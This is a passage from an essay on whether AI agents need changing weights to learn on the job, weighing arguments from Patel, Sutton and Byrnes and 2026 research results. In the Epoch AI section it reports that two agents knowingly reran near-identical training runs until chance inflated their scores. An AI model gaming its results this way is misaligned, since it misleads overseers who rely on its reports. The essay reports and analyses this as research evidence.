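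The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, accepts much of Patel's argument but rejects his claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. Greenblatt's best guess is that people mostly learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems could do the same, but they were worse at judging their own work and needed more experience for each improvement. He regards these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thinks something other than a failure to learn on the job was limiting the models of 2025 on most useful tasks.

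### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a more general view than Patel. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says, "We always act and we learn." He objects even to the term "continual learning" because he sees learning as never stopping.

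Sutton and Javed call their reason the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's summary, the world is "massively more complex than any agent or simulator", so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world. Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data a mistake, presumably because a simulator is also simpler than the world.

Suppose a model can store a million facts about workplaces, the world's workplaces contain a billion, and any one job requires a thousand. If the model stores facts at random, it will start a new job knowing roughly one of the thousand facts it needs. It can't store enough to prepare for every possible job, but learning the other 999 facts on the job would add only 0.1% to what it stores.

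This is a good argument for learning after training and, since jobs last longer than sessions, for persistence. It is a much weaker argument for changing the weights, because the 999 facts would fit in a folder. To establish that a big world requires changing the weights, Sutton and Javed would need to show that an agent also has to revise things a folder can't hold, such as how it perceives a scene or which features of a situation it notices.

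The numbers also depend on jobs having little in common. Patel himself doubts this for some work. He suspects that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot on the job, but that the millionth would rarely see anything important that all the others had missed. If he's right about consulting, a company could pool what its first few thousand agents learned and train the next model on it. Later agents would then start out knowing most of the trade, though they would still have to learn about each client.

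### Imitating a learner

In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues directly against relying on context. Language models first learn by imitation, since they train to predict text that people wrote. Byrnes considers a model trained to imitate a learner whose own weights are still changing over millions of small steps. The model's weights are fixed once its training ends, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary signals inside the network. Byrnes calls this "the impossible task of using only its activations, with fixed weights".

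Cotter and Conwell proved in 1990 that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms, so learning without changing the weights is not mathematically impossible. Byrnes also accepts that a language model could in principle carry out any computation by following written steps. But he denies that it would understand what it was doing, because in his view "understanding" has to be in the weights.

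He illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Could it answer tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks? Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't:

1. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them.
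2. In one pass through its layers, a model can build only a limited number of ideas on one another, because an early layer can't use what a later one has worked out.
3. The model can write notes, but on the next pass it reads them with the same weights as before. To a model that doesn't understand the textbook, notes on the textbook are just more of the textbook.

A human student with the same books would also find them unintelligible at first. But after some weeks her brain would have changed, and she could read a sentence about eigenvectors and add to what she already understood. Byrnes adds that her notes wouldn't help much if she sent them back in time to herself on the first day.

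The third step is where his critics disagree. Take the matrix and vector

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of $A$ is a nonzero vector that $A$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A model that had never encountered the concept could look up the rule for multiplication and write $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$ on separate lines. It could then compare the result, $(3, 3)$, with $(1, 1)$ and conclude that $v$ is an eigenvector, because $A$ makes it three times as long. Each line requires little computation and can use the results of earlier lines. Writing out the steps therefore gets around the limit set by the model's number of layers, at least when there is a procedure to follow.

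Byrnes could reply that following a recipe is what he meant by computing without understanding. His test uses questions where the model has to see which idea applies before it has a procedure. One critic in the comments below the post answers that a model could write itself better explanations than any textbook contains. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that the model can absorb quickly in a later pass, and teach it to try another when one fails. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that knew no linear algebra. The critic also argues that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since the field's basic concepts already exist.

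Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data, and reports that models do worst on unusual private code with many interrelated parts. The closest evidence for learning in context comes from games with invented rules, such as ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, where models learned things that were missing from their weights. But people can learn those games in minutes or hours, and the rules don't build on each other in long chains as the concepts of linear algebra do.

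Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't rule out language models that retrain themselves. He leaves open whether a program could collect a model's experience and train the model on it, and says the learning would then come from that program, not from imitation.

### Good notes and a new model every few months

Some people expect frozen models to learn jobs through a combination of two ordinary methods. First, while a model is in use, it keeps a short list of things it should always remember and detailed documents it can look up. Second, every few months, the developer releases a more capable model, which inherits the list and the documents.

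Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and leaves half of it free for the current task. If it adds 5,000 tokens to the short list each working day, the list will fill the other half in 100 working days. By then, a new model may be available to express the same lessons more briefly and move some of them into the documents. If the list grows by 1,000 tokens a day, it will take 500 working days, or about two years, to fill the same space.

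The notes contain details specific to the job, such as which client dislikes phone calls. The new model provides general ability and more recent public knowledge, but it has no information about that client unless someone gives it the notes. Using both is like replacing an employee every few months with a cleverer one who has read the predecessor's files.

Whether this avoids the need to change weights depends on what counts as the system. Each model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but the series of models improves partly because its developer keeps producing new weights. If the developer trained the next model partly on records of the job, this would be a slow way of updating the weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes such a transition in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, in which developers add a round of training every week, then every day, using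 more and more data from real work. No sharp line separates this process from continual learning.

Pooling experience from many copies could also make up for slow learning. A commenter on Patel's December essay imagines a company of AI agents that needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. The company might then learn faster than a person. The commenter accepts that pooling would fail for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand different places. It would also do little for a job that exists in only one office.

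### Whether weight-based learning is close

Others think models will soon update their own weights while they work. In August 2025, according to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei's remark, as quoted, doesn't describe the evidence, so it is hard to assess. The leading agents in this year's published tests still stored their experience in context and files.

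*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from January 2026, gives more detail. An overhang here means the necessary techniques may already exist but nobody has yet applied them at full scale. The essay relies mainly on two designs from Google. Titans adds a small memory network to the main model and changes the memory's weights when the input is surprising. Hope contains blocks that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new material while the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

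In one experiment, a version of Hope learned two rare languages in succession, Manchu and Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model largely lost the first language once it started the second. With memory that updated at three speeds, it did almost as well as when it learned one language alone. Keeping old knowledge while learning something new is closer to what an employee needs than passing a test of recall.

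But the largest Titans model in the essay had 760 million weights, and the largest built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion. Giving each customer different weights would also raise costs, because providers could no longer easily save money by processing many customers' requests together. According to the essay, early uses are therefore likely to be ones where a provider can compute updates offline and share them among many users. The essay describes continually updated weights for a single company as a more interesting possibility, which could be worth the cost if the model learned the company's work faster than an experienced new employee.

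Researchers in the field are more cautious. Ali Behrouz, lead author on the work behind Hope, told an investor that he doubted his results were enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu's standard for human-level learning is close to the one in Patel's example of the new employee. A system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and learn the answer without losing old memories.

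If weight-based methods reach leading models soon, Patel's forecast will have been too pessimistic. That wouldn't show that weights have to change, since a method can be useful even if another would also work. The essay argues that weights do have to change because context lets a model recombine the concepts it has, while new weights could give it new ones. This argument is similar to Byrnes's and still needs the same sort of test.

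### Research work in late 2026

The models that Patel rated in June 2025 are now several generations old. Three sets of results from autumn 2026 bear on different premises of his argument.

**Tasks inside one company.** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use AI agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

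These tasks come from one company with its own code and habits, and Patel thought such work would require months of experience. The results count against the strongest version of his first premise, since agents can evidently do much of this work without that experience. They don't show that an agent can do a researcher's job, because the job also includes deciding which tasks to do, and here the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents.

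The difference between monitoring and serving code could support Byrnes. Serving code is likely to be private, unusual and full of interacting parts, while monitoring a training run may draw more on general knowledge. But the difference could also arise because serving code is harder.

The rise from 23% to 46% seems to come more from new models than from experience, because OpenAI released stronger models during those months. That would fit the view that regular releases can provide much of the improvement that learning on the job would. But the figures don't separate the effects of new weights, better harnesses, accumulated notes and researchers who had learned what to delegate. They also don't show whether OpenAI trained any of the agents on records of its own research, so we can't tell from them whether a frozen model would have improved as much.

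On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics, all of which came from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

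Mathematicians often work on such problems for years and learn throughout. The model needed neither months of practice after training nor a teacher to correct it between attempts. These results challenge the view that original intellectual work always requires long learning on the job. They also challenge the view that models can only apply what others have already worked out, although a new proof may combine existing concepts without introducing a new one, and Byrnes doubts that models can introduce new concepts.

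These mathematical results hardly affect Patel's claim about employees. A mathematical problem comes with a complete statement, and its solution doesn't depend on an employer's preferences or on what happened last week. Patel had already said raw intelligence was not the main thing that makes people useful at work. The model also made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of the problems, so longer learning might have helped there.

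It isn't public whether the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked. A single prompt rules out coaching from a user, but a system could still train itself during the attempt. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompt and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell what happened during most of the attempts, or whether the model carried anything from one problem to the next.

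**Inventing a training method.** The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, the self-teaching method described earlier, which neither agent had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method didn't help.

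Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their results. An employee who did this would learn little from months of practice, because improvement depends on telling a real success from a lucky one. Greenblatt had named difficulty with this kind of self-assessment as one of the two main obstacles to learning from experience.

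A further comparison suggests that the failure came from the difficulty of carrying out the idea rather than from frozen weights. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had apparently learned the details of SDPO in training. It got the highest score but still fell short of the original paper. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers put the paper in its context. So having the knowledge in the weights or in the context was not enough. Because the models were different, their scores don't show which place was better for the knowledge.

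*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar outcome. In each, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed all the engineering, but the paper's authors rejected the results. Those authors had presumably spent far longer on the subject than the agents. That fits Patel's first premise, though the agents may also have failed because of poor research judgement, which more time might not have improved.

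### A trial in a real job

None of these results comes from following one agent in one job for months, which is the situation Patel's argument is about. A company could test the argument directly.

The company would choose a job with many similar but never identical tasks and a manager whose preferences matter, such as editing videos for one channel. It would keep the same model, with the same weights, for six months, even if the developer released a better one. Several kinds of worker would start on the same day:

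- **An agent that keeps its experience.** It can save notes, examples, programs and a complete searchable record of its work.
- **The same agent without its experience.** The company deletes everything the agent saved at the end of each day. Both agents get the same instructions and the same amount of computation.
- **Human recruits.** They are qualified but new to the company, and they receive the same feedback as the agents.
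- **An agent whose weights change.** It keeps everything that the first agent keeps and also trains on its work each night.

Each month, every worker would do a set of held-out tasks, and the manager would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The company would also record how much of the manager's time each worker used, since an agent that needs constant correction isn't doing the job. Halfway through, the company could change the channel's format to see which workers give up old habits. Because recruits and managers vary, the company would have to repeat the trial in many teams.

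The length matters a great deal. Suppose the recruits start with 40% of their edits acceptable and reach 80% after six months, while the agent with its notes goes from 55% to 75%. If both improve steadily, the recruits catch up after $m$ months, where

$$40 + \tfrac{40}{6}\,m = 55 + \tfrac{20}{6}\,m,$$

which gives $m = 4.5$. After three months, the agent would still be ahead by 65% to 60%, and a shorter trial would have missed Patel's point entirely. If the agent without its notes stayed at 55%, the notes would account for the whole 20-point gain, half as much as the recruits gained.

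| Result after six months | What it would mean for this job |
|---|---|
| Both frozen agents match the recruits | The job doesn't require learning that persists across sessions |
| Only the frozen agent with its notes matches them | Persistence matters, and notes are enough |
| Only the agent with changing weights matches them | Frozen weights held this model back |
| No agent matches them | This model can't learn the job by either method |

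The first two results would be stronger evidence than the last two. One frozen model that learned an ordinary job as well as people do would disprove the claim that learning such a job requires new weights. If a model failed, a better model might still succeed with the same notes. The company should also include at least one job like the biologist's, in which people learn to see something they can't describe, because notes are most likely to fail there.
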